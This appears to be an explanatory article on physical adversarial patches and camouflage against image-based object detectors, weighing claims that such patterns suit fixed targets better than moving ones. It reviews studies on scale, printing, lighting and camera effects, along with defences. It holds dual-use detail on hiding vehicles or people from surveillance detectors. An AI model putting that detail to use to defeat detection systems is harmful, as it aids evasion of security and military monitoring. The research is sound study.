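# Adversarial attacks on moving and stationary targets: why patterns that fool image recognition suit fixed objects better than people and vehicles in motion

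## What is an adversarial attack on an object detector, and who says moving targets are harder to hide?

An adversarial attack on an image-recognition system is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that causes the software to err. Unlike ordinary camouflage, which works on human eyes, an adversarial pattern is calculated using a model, and it can look garish to a person while making a truck disappear from a computer's list of detected objects. Szegedy and colleagues first described the weakness in 2013, in programs that label photographs. Research on attacks involving real objects and real cameras then grew, and *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 papers.

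Armed forces follow this research because they collect more aerial and satellite imagery than analysts can review, and they want software to pick out the vehicles, aircraft and command posts. A print or paint scheme that defeats the software would be a cheap disguise. Some defence analysts have concluded that it would be practical for large stationary objects but a poor disguise for moving people and vehicles. The claim appears in a report from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, and in an article by a British artillery officer, Patrick Hinton (2023), *Adversarial AI*.

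### From pixels to boxes, and how an attack removes a box

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and classifies them. It takes the image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel in a colour picture. A neural network passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, whose weights (the multipliers at each step) come from training on labelled examples. The last layer produces candidate boxes, often many and overlapping. Each has four numbers that fix its position and size, a class such as "truck", and a confidence score. The software then discards every candidate whose score is below a reporting threshold. If all the candidates around a truck fall below it, the truck is absent from the output and the operator gets no warning. An attacker can therefore hide the truck by lowering those scores enough, without making the model classify it as something else.

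To lower the scores, the attacker calculates how much the score would change if each pixel value increased slightly. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. Developers use the same mathematics to train a model, except that they adjust the weights instead of the image. Zhang and colleagues describe the common method as preparing a model, calculating the gradient of some objective with respect to the input, and changing the input in the direction that produces the most errors.

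A simplified detector shows how small changes to many pixels can hide an object. It takes in 1,000 grey pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the products. It then converts the sum *z* into a confidence score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) and reports an object if the score is above 0.5. A truck produces a sum of 1.0 and a score of 0.73, so the detector reports it. An attacker then darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the sum by 0.0015, so together they lower it by 1.5, to −0.5. The score falls to 0.38 and the detector no longer reports the truck, though each pixel has changed by only 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by about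 0.05.

An attacker who paints a pattern on an object cannot change every pixel in the image. Suppose the attacker controls only 50 of the 1,000 pixels, all of them mid-grey. Changes of 0.03 would lower the sum by only 0.075. Turning those 50 pixels fully black or fully white lowers it by 1.25, and the score drops to 0.44, again below the threshold. This is roughly why adversarial prints are so loud, since the attacker controls few pixels and each has to change a lot. The sum falls only if the right shades line up with the right weights, and that alignment is lost if the pattern shifts sideways or shrinks in the image. Real networks tolerate such shifts better than this toy model does, but only within limits.

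Attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each, because real networks are not simple sums. Wang and colleagues describe the general attack as a search for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where x is the clean image, f is the network, and the size of δ stays under a limit ε. That size can be measured as the largest change to any pixel (0.03 in the first attack above), the number of pixels that change (50 in the second), or the Euclidean length of δ.

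### What kind of attack, on what kind of system

Early research attacked classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Surveillance needs a detector, which also locates the object, because images aren't cropped to the target in advance. This difference matters when reading success rates, because a wrong label means a classifier has failed, but a detector that draws a good box around a Jeep and labels it "building" still shows an analyst where to look.

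A digital attack edits the image file, as in the toy example, while a physical attack changes the object or scene before the camera records it. Zhang and colleagues leave digital attacks out when considering military uses, arguing that anyone who can alter a sensor's data inside the enemy's network can already do worse things there. The remaining attacks use stickers, paint and fabric, so the attacker has to compute the pattern on a computer, then manufacture it and put it outdoors.

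An adversarial perturbation is a change computed from a model to make that model err. It can take two main physical forms. An adversarial patch, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017, occupies one region and can be printed on a poster or sticker. Adversarial camouflage covers most or all of an object's surface, like a paint scheme on a vehicle or printed fabric on a person. Patches are easier to make and attach, but Wang and colleagues note that a patch works only in a specific view, and that attackers commonly compute it as if it lay on a flat plane even when the real surface curves. Camouflage fits curved bodies better, but it has to cover much more of the object.

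The aim can differ too. Hiding means causing a false negative, a real object that the detector leaves out. Decoys cause false positives, objects that are not there, and enough of them can swamp the people who check the alarms. RAND studied hiding only and left decoys for later work, so its scepticism does not extend to them. (Decoys have a cost of their own, since every false alarm gives the defender an example on which to retrain.)

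All of this happens after the model has finished training. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls it an evasion attack and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training process or its data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) reports that a team at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory poisoned a detector by training it to output "teddy bear" whenever a bull's-eye pattern appeared together with a person. An attacker needs access to the model's training to do this, but can place a patch on a roof with only a good guess about how the finished model behaves.

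### What knowledge of the model is worth

Experiments have to determine how good the guess must be. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. The attacker then usually trains a substitute model, computes the pattern on it, and hopes that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works against the target model.

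Zhang and colleagues measured the difference on a deliberately small problem, using CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 images, each 32 pixels square, in ten equally common classes such as cars, dogs and ships. Their classifier was right on 73% of clean images. They then attacked it five times with a one-step gradient method, varying what the attacker knew. When the attacker lacked a piece of information, they assumed the attacker guessed it wrong.

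| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so an attacker with full knowledge pushed the model's accuracy slightly below chance. More surprisingly, an attacker with no knowledge still removed most of the classifier's accuracy, leaving it only ten percentage points higher than under the full-knowledge attack. When the team blurred the attacker's training images to imitate different sensors, accuracy rose only to 20%.

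These numbers may not apply to a truck in a field, because the attack was digital, could edit every pixel, and targeted a classifier of thumbnails rather than a detector. RAND's researchers also suspect that the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that even an uninformed attacker ends up with a near copy of the target model. They caution that results will vary from case to case and suggest that the Pentagon run similar tests on the models it uses. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that secrecy alone protects a detector. In their later desert trial, the researchers gave the attacker complete knowledge of the models and the printed patches still performed poorly, so a lack of knowledge was not the cause.

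### The claim and its origin

RAND bases its version of the claim on the size of the pattern needed. Zhang and colleagues infer from a trial in which a drone filmed a Jeep that a pattern meant for distant airborne cameras would have to be at least as large as a football field. A pattern of that size, they write, is "feasible only for relatively stationary or semipermanent high-value targets". It could not fit on a vehicle's roof or be worked into its camouflage paint. They add that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, they estimate that software would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, which is often enough to track it in many cases.

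Only the second argument involves time, and neither is a claim that movement itself spoils a pattern. RAND's report also treats fixed targets as an exception to its overall finding, which is that adversarial hiding poses less risk to American military systems than the academic literature implies, and that older methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better. Its trial used a Jeep that drove around the site. The team did not show that a disguise held on a building or a runway, so the claim that these patterns suit fixed targets is an inference.

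Hinton draws the contrast more broadly, writing that adversarial attacks appear "much more suited to disguising a static object, rather than one that is moving", such as a person. He argues that changing perspectives and various kinds of noise make the deception hard to keep up outside the laboratory. People often attribute the article to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank where Hinton was a visiting fellow until the end of August 2023. RUSI's page lists the piece, dated 4 September 2023, but gives the publisher as The Alan Turing Institute, which ran it in a series of expert analyses. The article is better read as one officer's assessment than as the institute's position.

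Both publications rest on the same fairly narrow empirical evidence. Hinton ran no trial of his own. He cites an experiment with a detection every 3.3 seconds and patches the size of football fields, and both figures match RAND's. In the RAND report, the 3.3-second figure is a calculation that assumes a 99% success rate, for a vehicle that was never painted. Hinton's summary omits that assumption and presents the figure as an experimental result from patches in camouflage paint.

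### What "moving" stands for

Most detectors process video one frame at a time, which Zhang and colleagues give as a reason their results should apply to still pictures as well as film. Apart from some blur, a single frame doesn't directly show whether an object was moving. So if patterns do fail more often on moving targets, the cause must lie largely in several other things that tend to accompany movement.

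Size is the one RAND relies on. Hangars and depots are bigger than people and cars, so they can carry bigger patterns. But size is only loosely linked to movement, since a moving target can be as large as a container ship and a stationary one as small as a parked motorcycle. Drenkow and colleagues varied the conditions under which a patch had to work and found that its scale was a driving factor in its success, an effect that doesn't require movement.

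Movement can also change the camera's view of a target. A walking person turns and bends, and their clothing folds. A vehicle shows its front, then its side. The Johns Hopkins team found that patches optimised to work over a wide span of rotations became a "jack-of-all-trades, master of none". But the view depends on the object's position relative to the camera, and either can move. A drone circling a parked truck records it from every side, at changing distances and with different light on each pass. Hinton, who opens with fighter jets sitting on an airfield under coloured patches, later concedes that such patches would have to keep working while the sensor flies all the way over. Conversely, a car that passes under a traffic camera in a fixed lane shows the camera nearly the same sequence of angles as every other car.

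Full-motion video, which is continuous footage from an aircraft or drone at perhaps 30 frames a second, gives a detector hundreds of chances to recognise a vehicle in a short time. A fixed site may appear in only one satellite picture on a given day, which favours the disguise. But satellites keep photographing the site for years, so the other side has ample time to notice something odd and retrain the model on it.

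A moving target's background also changes. Someone disguising a building knows exactly what surrounds it and can prepare the pattern for that setting. A vehicle may drive from a town through a forest and onto sand in one day, and RAND doubts that an attacker could produce patterns that work across such varied terrain. A vehicle that never leaves its base, however, has a background nearly as predictable as that of the base itself.

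Apart from these, movement itself can blur the image, and something that changes place between frames attracts attention whatever its colours. Movement also gives a tracker, software that links detections across frames into the path of one object, something to follow. These effects are a smaller part of the claim than its wording suggests. *AdvScene* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate patches, lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensing noise as the variations that a physical attack has to survive. It does not list movement separately, though movement alters several of these.

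Some recent experiments also contradict the claim, taken at face value. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that a detection system completely failed to register volunteers who wore printed patches 24 cm square while going about normal activities. People in motion can evidently be hidden from some detectors under some conditions. But the patches worked best when the wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, where even a small print fills a fair part of the picture, and an aircraft's camera is hundreds or thousands of metres away. Isolating the effect of movement would require filming the same pattern on the same object at the same distance, once parked and once driving. Neither RAND nor Hinton reports such a comparison.

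## Why does a pattern fail when its size in the image changes?

An object's size in a picture depends on its distance from the camera, so a pattern on a parked truck shrinks in footage from a drone climbing away from it. Researchers have found that many patterns stop working after modest changes in size. Shrinking removes fine detail and changes the spacing of the detail that remains.

### Lost detail and altered spacing

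An object facing the camera is roughly *f* × *W* / *d* pixels wide in the image, where *W* is the object's width, *d* is its distance and *f* is the focal length of the lens in pixels. A video camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has an *f* of about 1,660. With that camera, a print 4 feet (1.22 m) wide is about 200 pixels across at 10 m, 20 pixels at 100 m and 2 pixels at 1 km. Its height shrinks as well, so the total falls from about 40,000 pixels to 400 and then to 4.

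Each pixel records the average light from the area it covers. Suppose the print is a checkerboard and each square fills exactly one pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers four squares, two black and two white, and records mid-grey. Enlarging the picture afterwards can't restore the checkerboard. A camera needs at least two pixels for each repeat of a pattern, one for the dark part and one for the light. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), a paper on patterns for vehicle roofs, treats this sampling limit as a hard constraint on the attacker. At a given ground sample distance (the width of ground that one pixel covers), only structure coarser than the limit reaches the model, however the attacker scales the patch.

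Coarser detail survives, but its spacing in pixels changes. The attacker fits the pattern to the model's weights, which apply to pixels regardless of how much of the painted surface each pixel covers. Suppose the weights of the toy detector described earlier are +0.05, +0.05, −0.05, −0.05, repeating. The attacker turns two mid-grey pixels black, the next two white, and so on, and every eight pixels lower the sum by 0.2. From twice as far away, the stripes are one pixel wide. The camera still records every stripe, but half the pixels now raise the sum by as much as the other half lower it, so the attack has no effect.

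Smaller changes in size have a similar effect, but the mismatch builds up gradually across the patch. If the same stripes shrink to 90% of their width, they repeat every 3.6 pixels instead of every four. They are completely out of step with the weights after 18 pixels and back in step after 36, so on a wide patch the stretches that help the attack and those that hinder it largely cancel. Real networks are less sensitive to changes in size, because they apply the same small filters at every position and developers train them on objects of many sizes. That training helps a detector recognise trucks of many sizes, but it does not keep an adversarial pattern working at all of them.

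### The stop-sign dispute

An early demonstration came from Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They photographed stop signs from a car and computed perturbed versions of 100 of them to defeat YOLO, a widely used detector. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, equivalent to a few metres for a full-sized sign. With their iterative attack, which builds up the change in many small steps, the detector found 29% of the perturbed signs and 65% of the clean ones at 0.5 m, a ratio of 45%. At 1.5 m it found 27% and 28%, a ratio of 96%, so the perturbation made little difference at that distance.

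The detector did about equally badly on the perturbed signs at both distances, but its performance on clean signs was less than half as good at 1.5 m as at 0.5 m. So the rise from 45% to 96% doesn't prove by itself that the pattern had faded, since the attack also had fewer detections to prevent. A stricter count by the same team supports their view that it had faded. Among signs that the detector recognised when clean, the share that it also recognised when perturbed rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m, although the second figure is based on at most about 28 signs.

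Lu and colleagues also report a counterexample. Their one-step attack on a separate traffic-sign classifier produced coarser patterns. With these, the detection rate relative to clean signs fell from 70% at 0.5 m to 23% at 1.5 m, so the attack worked better from farther away. The test used only 30 signs, and the 23% reflects two perturbed signs detected against nine clean ones. Still, the result fits the team's conclusion that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and weakens on either side of it. *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) reports the same effect for simple shapes meant to fool infrared pedestrian detectors at 2 to 6 m. Line patterns worked best at 5 m and less well nearer and farther, while triangles worked best at 6 m, the longest distance tested.

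Finally, the Illinois team drove a car with a camera on its windscreen towards printed signs. The perturbations rarely had any effect, and the only clear error was that the detector labelled one sign a sports ball for two frames. The team thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity of little practical importance if nobody could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. They also admitted that their attack was not ideal, because much of it targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to stop signs.

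Two other teams soon showed that a better attack could work as the distance changed. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) simulated changes in the sign's position and size while computing the pattern. They then filmed the sign while approaching it from 30 feet (9 m) away, until it left the picture. A newer version of YOLO missed the sign in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The team found that pixelated patterns became less effective as the camera moved away and that smoother ones worked from farther away, as expected when fine detail is averaged out. Even the smoother patterns failed when distance or poor light left only the sign's shape, main colour and lettering clear.

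Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended the range to 25 m and found that signs became easier to hide with distance. Their patterns succeeded in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m, compared with 70% at 10 to 15 m. They suggested that the detector is easier to fool at long range because it is worse at recognising distant signs. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a similar trend for a person walking between 5 and 30 m from the camera. In good light, the detectors reliably recognised the person without the pattern across their working ranges, but with the pattern their confidence kept falling as the distance grew.

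Other experiments had the opposite result. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) found its patterns less effective at greater distances, because the camera captured them with lower quality. The results are compatible if distance weakens both the pattern and the detector's ability to recognise the object, and the outcome depends on which fails first. Decoys, which make a detector report an object that isn't there, help to separate the two effects because they don't benefit when the detector misses distant objects. When Zhao and colleagues tried to make a detector report a nonexistent stop sign, they did best at close range, and on a sunny day the success rate dropped rapidly beyond 15 m. To lengthen the range, they nested one pattern inside another, so that the whole poster worked from far away and its centre worked from nearby.

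These tests cover very different distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tests patches at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and treats 1.5 m as typical of long-range surveillance. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success from 2.5 to 20 m, an eightfold change in apparent size, and notes that some earlier methods worked only between about 3 and 6 m. These results are good evidence that designers can make a pattern work over a wider range of distances, but they are of little help in predicting how it would perform against aircraft, which film from so far away that a person-sized print may occupy only a handful of pixels.

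### A change of about a tenth

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of scale in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, the technical paper behind RAND's desert trial. They digitally inserted a patch into a satellite picture, where it disrupted the detector. When they shrank the patch to 89.5% of its original width and left the rest of the picture alone, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the patch as it was and shrank the background by the same amount.

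A pattern's apparent width is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera, so it shrinks to 89.5% when the camera is about 12% farther away (1/0.895 ≈ 1.12). A drone at 400 feet, the height of most of RAND's footage, would produce this change by climbing another 47 feet. A satellite 500 km up could produce roughly the same change by photographing a site at a slant of 26 degrees instead of from directly above. Keeping the target still doesn't prevent these changes because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the side that is hiding cannot control the angle or image scaling the other side uses.

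The test is weak evidence for a general threshold because it is a single illustrated example and the detector was poor. On clean satellite pictures, the detector had a mean average precision of 0.05, while the winner of a public competition on the same dataset reached 0.28. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds objects and places boxes around them. Also, neither version of the test exactly reproduces a camera moving back, which would shrink the patch and its surroundings together.

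The pattern's spacing also doesn't easily explain the second version, since the patch kept all its pixels. The detector may have resized each picture to a standard size before processing it, as Lu and colleagues say theirs did. In that case, shrinking the background would leave the patch about 12% too large instead of too small. The patch may also have depended on its size relative to the objects around it, and we can't tell from this example which explanation is right.

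Hartnett and colleagues tried to make one patch more tolerant of size changes by varying its size at random during training. This is a simple form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. The technique "did not improve the results", but it has helped others with stop signs, so the failure may be due more to the limited work on this one patch than to a general barrier. The team had limited computing and engineering resources and says it did not explore the possible settings systematically.

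A patch can also fail because of the images used to train it. *CDUPatch* (2025), a paper on patches for visible and infrared cameras, observes that common aerial datasets show most vehicles from fixed altitudes, so patches trained on them work poorly at other sizes. It addresses this by cropping vehicles at several resolutions and adding a new dataset of more than 2,000 image pairs taken from varied distances. More varied training can help the attacker find a pattern that works at several spacings, but it can't restore detail that the camera didn't record.

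### How large would the pattern have to be?

One of the patches that Hartnett and colleagues made was 160 pixels wide, and the satellite pictures used to make it had a ground sample distance of 0.3 m. At that scale the patch covers 160 × 0.3 = 48 m on each side, or 2,304 square metres. The researchers printed it on paper 4 feet wide, about one-fortieth of that width. In a satellite picture with the same ground sample distance, the print would be only about 4 pixels across and would cover about 16 pixels in total, compared with 25,600 in the original patch.

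Finer imagery changes the sums a great deal:

| Ground sample distance | Width on the ground of a 160-pixel patch | Pixels across a 4-foot print | Pixels along a 4.5 m vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 48 m | 4 | 15 |
| 0.15 m | 24 m | 8 | 30 |
| 0.05 m | 8 m | 24 | 90 |
| 0.01 m | 1.6 m | 122 | 450 |

The first two rows match the satellite and aircraft datasets that Hartnett and colleagues used. The other two are closer to what a low-flying drone might record. The video camera in the earlier example would reach 0.05 m per pixel at a height of about 83 m, and 0.01 m at about 17 m.

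Zhang and colleagues claim that a useful pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field. They attribute this to the scaling problem at long distances but show no calculation. An American football field is about 49 m wide and 110 m long with its end zones, so the 48 m patch would nearly span its width and cover a little under half of it. The team also made a patch of 320 pixels, which would be 96 m wide at the same scale and have a larger area than the whole field. The estimate therefore roughly matches the size of RAND's digital patches at the scale of its satellite pictures, which may be how the team arrived at it.

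If so, the estimate assumes that the other side's images have a ground sample distance of about 0.3 m. With 0.05 m imagery, the 160-pixel patch is 8 m wide, which is still far too big for a car roof but would fit on many ordinary buildings. With 0.01 m imagery, it is 1.6 m wide, not much larger than the print that RAND used.

Distance alone doesn't determine the ground sample distance, which also depends on the camera. Zhang and colleagues contrast the 0.4 km between camera and target in their trial with 250 km in a plausible military case. They found that the patterns were no longer clear in the drone's images above about 100 feet. To fill as many pixels at 250 km as it did at 100 feet with the same camera, the print would have to be 10 km wide. A print the size of a football field would be enough only if the distant camera had a lens that resolved detail roughly a hundred times finer, as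 one would expect of equipment built for the job.

The estimate also assumes that a pattern needs about 160 pixels on each side. The team tested two sizes and did not look for the minimum. Its digital tests show that extra pixels can help. On aircraft pictures at 0.15 m per pixel, a detector's mean average precision was 0.45 without a patch, 0.19 with the 160-pixel patch and zero with the 320-pixel one. Part of the drop came from the patch covering things up, since a 320-pixel patch of random noise lowered the score to 0.27.

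These patches also had a harder task than vehicle paint would have. Each patch had to draw a detector's attention away from everything nearby, whereas paint on a truck has to hide only that truck. At 0.3 m per pixel, the truck is perhaps 15 or 20 pixels long, and nobody has shown that its paint must be as large as a 160-pixel patch to hide it. The 48 m figure shows only that a satellite camera would not record this kind of patch intact if it were printed small enough to fit on a vehicle.

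A large pattern doesn't have to be on the target. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* cites earlier research in which a patch placed in the background suppressed detection. A vehicle could in principle park beside a pattern too big for it to carry, but it would lose the protection when it drove away.

### An attack that kept its own size

In 2024, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, reported what looks like the opposite finding in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*. They used a public set of videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a pickup truck, each driving round a circle 100 m across at about 16 km/h. The cameras filmed from 1,000 to 5,000 m away, and the team used the videos taken at up to 4,500 m. They trained a version of YOLO on daytime infrared footage,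 computed one faint perturbation from the videos taken at 1,500 m, and applied it to the videos from the other distances.

| Distance | Detector's score without the perturbation | Score with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
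| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The scores are again mean average precision. The average reduction was 88.6%. The abstract gives a median above 95%, but the median of these seven figures is about 90%. The arrangement of the perturbation's pixels mattered, since shuffling them cut the reduction to 16%, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because at 4,500 m the detector could barely find the vehicles even without the perturbation.

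This attack was digital, however, and the researchers laid the perturbation over the whole frame. It therefore had the same number of pixels in every video, while the vehicles appeared a third as large at 4,500 m as at 1,500 m. A pattern painted on a tank would have shrunk along with the tank. The study shows that one perturbation can hide vehicles of many apparent sizes if the perturbation stays the same size. That is consistent with the idea that patches in the field fail because they lose pixels, but it does not show that a painted pattern would work over the same range of distances.

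It is also unclear how much training for scale contributed to the good results. To allow for different distances, van Lier and colleagues randomly resized the pictures while training both the detector and the perturbation, but they did not report a comparison run without this step. The results may instead come mainly from an attack that could alter every pixel in the frame.

### Checking the picture at several sizes

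A defender can also exploit the pattern's sensitivity to size. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software enlarge and shrink each incoming picture, run models suited to different object sizes on the copies, and combine the results. Resizing affects the pattern much as a change of distance would, and it takes only computing time. If a pattern is as sensitive as the one in the 89.5% example, shrinking the picture by a tenth might be enough for the detector to find the truck again. The attacker has to fool the detector on every copy to keep the truck hidden. If the truck is detected in one copy but not in another, the defender has a reason to have an analyst look.

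If running several models would cost too much, they suggest investing in one that can recognise targets at the smallest possible scale. The defender can then film from farther away, and the attacker needs a larger pattern to cover the same number of pixels.

Both approaches have drawbacks. Each extra copy can produce false alarms, and a defender who acts on a detection from any copy is exposed to the errors of all of them. Resizing also adds no information. A vehicle that is 15 pixels long has only 7 or 8 in a half-size copy, which may be too few for the detector, and enlarging it only spreads the same 15 pixels over a bigger area. The method is best suited to large or nearby objects.

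This defense may also not stop a well-made pattern. Zhao and colleagues fooled a version of YOLO that already looks for objects at three internal scales and reports one if any of the three finds it. They also expect simple image processing, including rescaling, to fail against their patterns, because they computed them under many simulated changes of size and angle. RAND's patches lacked that tolerance, so the two teams' expectations don't really conflict. But a pattern must cover enough pixels in the image to have this tolerance. With the example camera, a 30-inch stop sign is still about 50 pixels wide at 25 m, more than three times the length of a car in a satellite picture at 0.3 m per pixel.

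## What do light, weather, printing and the camera do to a pattern?

Ink, daylight, air and the camera all alter a pattern before it reaches the detector, even if it covers plenty of pixels. Wang and colleagues separate the losses caused by equipment, such as printer error and camera noise, from those caused by the surroundings, such as shadow. It also matters whether a loss is random, varying from pixel to pixel and frame to frame, or systematic, changing the pattern the same way each time. Most are systematic, and movement adds to only some of them.

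| Step | What happens to the pattern | Type of loss | Does movement add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Vivid colours come out muted | Systematic | No |
| Surface gloss | Reflected sunlight hides part of it | Systematic for a given angle | Yes, the bright spot slides as the object turns |
| Sun and shadow | Brightness and hue change | Systematic | Yes, if the object passes in and out of shade |
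| Haze | Contrast falls | Systematic | No |
| Lens | Light spreads into neighbouring pixels | Systematic | No, but movement adds a blur of its own |
| Sensor noise | Pixel values fluctuate | Random | Indirectly, through shorter exposures |
| Exposure control | Very bright or dark areas lose all detail | Systematic | Yes, if the light changes along the route |
| Colour processing | Hues shift and fine colour detail blurs | Systematic | No |
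| Compression | Fine detail disappears | Systematic | Probably |
| Resizing | Neighbouring pixels merge | Systematic | No |

### Ink and surface

A pattern can lose some of its effect before it is printed. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 in a pattern computed for a different car. They had to stretch and crop the pattern to fit, then use software to enlarge the artwork, which was sized for a 1:24 scale model. They list both steps among the likely reasons the wrap worked less well outdoors than on screen, but they did not measure how much each one contributed.

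The printer then has to reproduce the pattern's on-screen colours, and ink cannot match the most vivid of them. Attackers allow for this with a non-printability score (NPS), which adds up the distance from each pixel *p* in the pattern to the nearest colour *c* that the printer can produce: NPS = Σ min ‖p − c‖. A pattern of three pixels that lie 0, 10 and 20 units from their nearest printable colours scores 30. Attackers penalise high scores while computing the pattern, which pushes its colours towards printable ones.

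The score depends on an accurate list of printable colours, but *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* notes that researchers typically use a generic one. Its team printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median colour error was 14.4 units, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the average colour intensity fell by 46%. The same printer should make much the same error on every copy, so an attacker can measure the error and allow for it.

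Designing a patch around the colours a printer can produce weakens it surprisingly little. The team computed patches with an evenly spaced set of colours and with the colours its printer had produced, then compared them in simulated aerial pictures. The realistic colours made the patch reliably weaker against two of four object detectors, by one or two percentage points. They made it stronger against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The detector results are weak evidence either way, because no patch beat an ordinary decal of the same size by more than 2.6 points.

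Hue mattered more than the team expected. The team tried three random palettes with the same number of colours, lightness and intensity as the printer's, but with different hues. Against one segmentation model, the patches succeeded 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% of the time. The team ran each palette only once. It also computed a new patch for each palette, so these figures don't show how an unplanned hue shift would affect a finished patch.

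The same researchers also printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken from a scaled height within the simulated range, the decal never hid the vehicle. The test was too small to show whether the printed decal worked less well than the simulated one. The simulation had predicted a success rate of 12.1%, and after 21 failures the true rate could still be as high as 13.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/21), at 95% confidence).

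Gloss is harder to plan for than ink because the position of a highlight on a shiny panel depends on the angles between the sun, the surface and the camera. The highlight moves when a car turns a corner, but also when a drone circles a parked car. Di and colleagues chose a matte film because reflected sunlight would have added false detail to the pattern.

### Light and weather

Shade makes a surface darker and usually bluer, since most of the light there comes from the sky. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) includes a table of outdoor tests credited to Du and colleagues (2022). It gives the detector's average confidence in a car with a printed patch on its roof, divided by its confidence without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. In two sets of tests on a side street, the ratio was 0.25 in sun and 0.26 in shade,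 then 0.29 in sun and 0.20 in shade. In a car park it was 0.51 and 0.75 in sun and 0.21 in shade, though those tests involved different vehicles. The patch still worked in shade in all of these tests, and shade may have strengthened the attack in some.

Di and colleagues found the opposite in fading light. YOLOv5, a version of the YOLO detector, missed their wrapped car 17.0% of the time by day but only 7.6% between late afternoon and twilight. They think the camera could no longer record the fine texture, so the detector relied on the car's outline, wheels and windows. That is plausible, but they did not photograph the unwrapped car in the evening for comparison. Another detector, Faster R-CNN, missed the wrapped car 10.4% of the time by day and 0.5% in the evening. It missed the unwrapped car even more often by day, 13.6% of the time, so the wrap can't explain those daytime misses. The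 car may simply have been easier to detect in the evening photographs.

Time of day made a modest difference in the decal study's simulated pictures. A patch's success rate against one segmentation model was 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening. The success rate varied more with altitude, falling from 69% to 4% over the range.

Haze scatters some of the object's light away and adds grey light of its own, so contrast falls throughout the picture. Woo and Lee tested the effects of weather digitally, by adding simulated fog, rain, snow and changes of brightness or season to aerial pictures. A patch on a car's roof lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 73% in unaltered pictures and 64% with weather, so the weather did weaken the patch. But it did far more damage to the detector, whose mean average precision on cars without patches fell from 0.56 to 0.34. With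 the patch, precision was 0.06 in unaltered pictures and 0.07 in bad weather. (Merely covering the roof accounted for much of this, as a random pattern brought precision down to 0.20 in unaltered pictures.)

Woo and Lee also conclude that including weather in a patch's training doesn't help. Their confidence figures support this, but the detector's precision was slightly lower with the weather-trained patches in every case, which suggests that the training does help.

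### Inside the camera

The lens spreads light from each point of the scene over a small area, which softens sharp edges in the pattern. The sensor then adds noise. *ISPCloak* (2026) describes two kinds: shot noise, which depends on how much light arrives, and read noise, which comes from the electronics and doesn't depend on the light. Shot noise grows with the square root of the light. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons typically varies by 100, or 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by 10, or 10%. This is one reason pictures look grainy at dusk.

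The camera also sets its exposure for the whole scene. If a white roof in full sun is too bright for the sensor, the camera records every pale shade on it as the same white, and no later processing can separate them. A vehicle that drives from bright sand into a wood may appear too dark for several frames while the camera adjusts.

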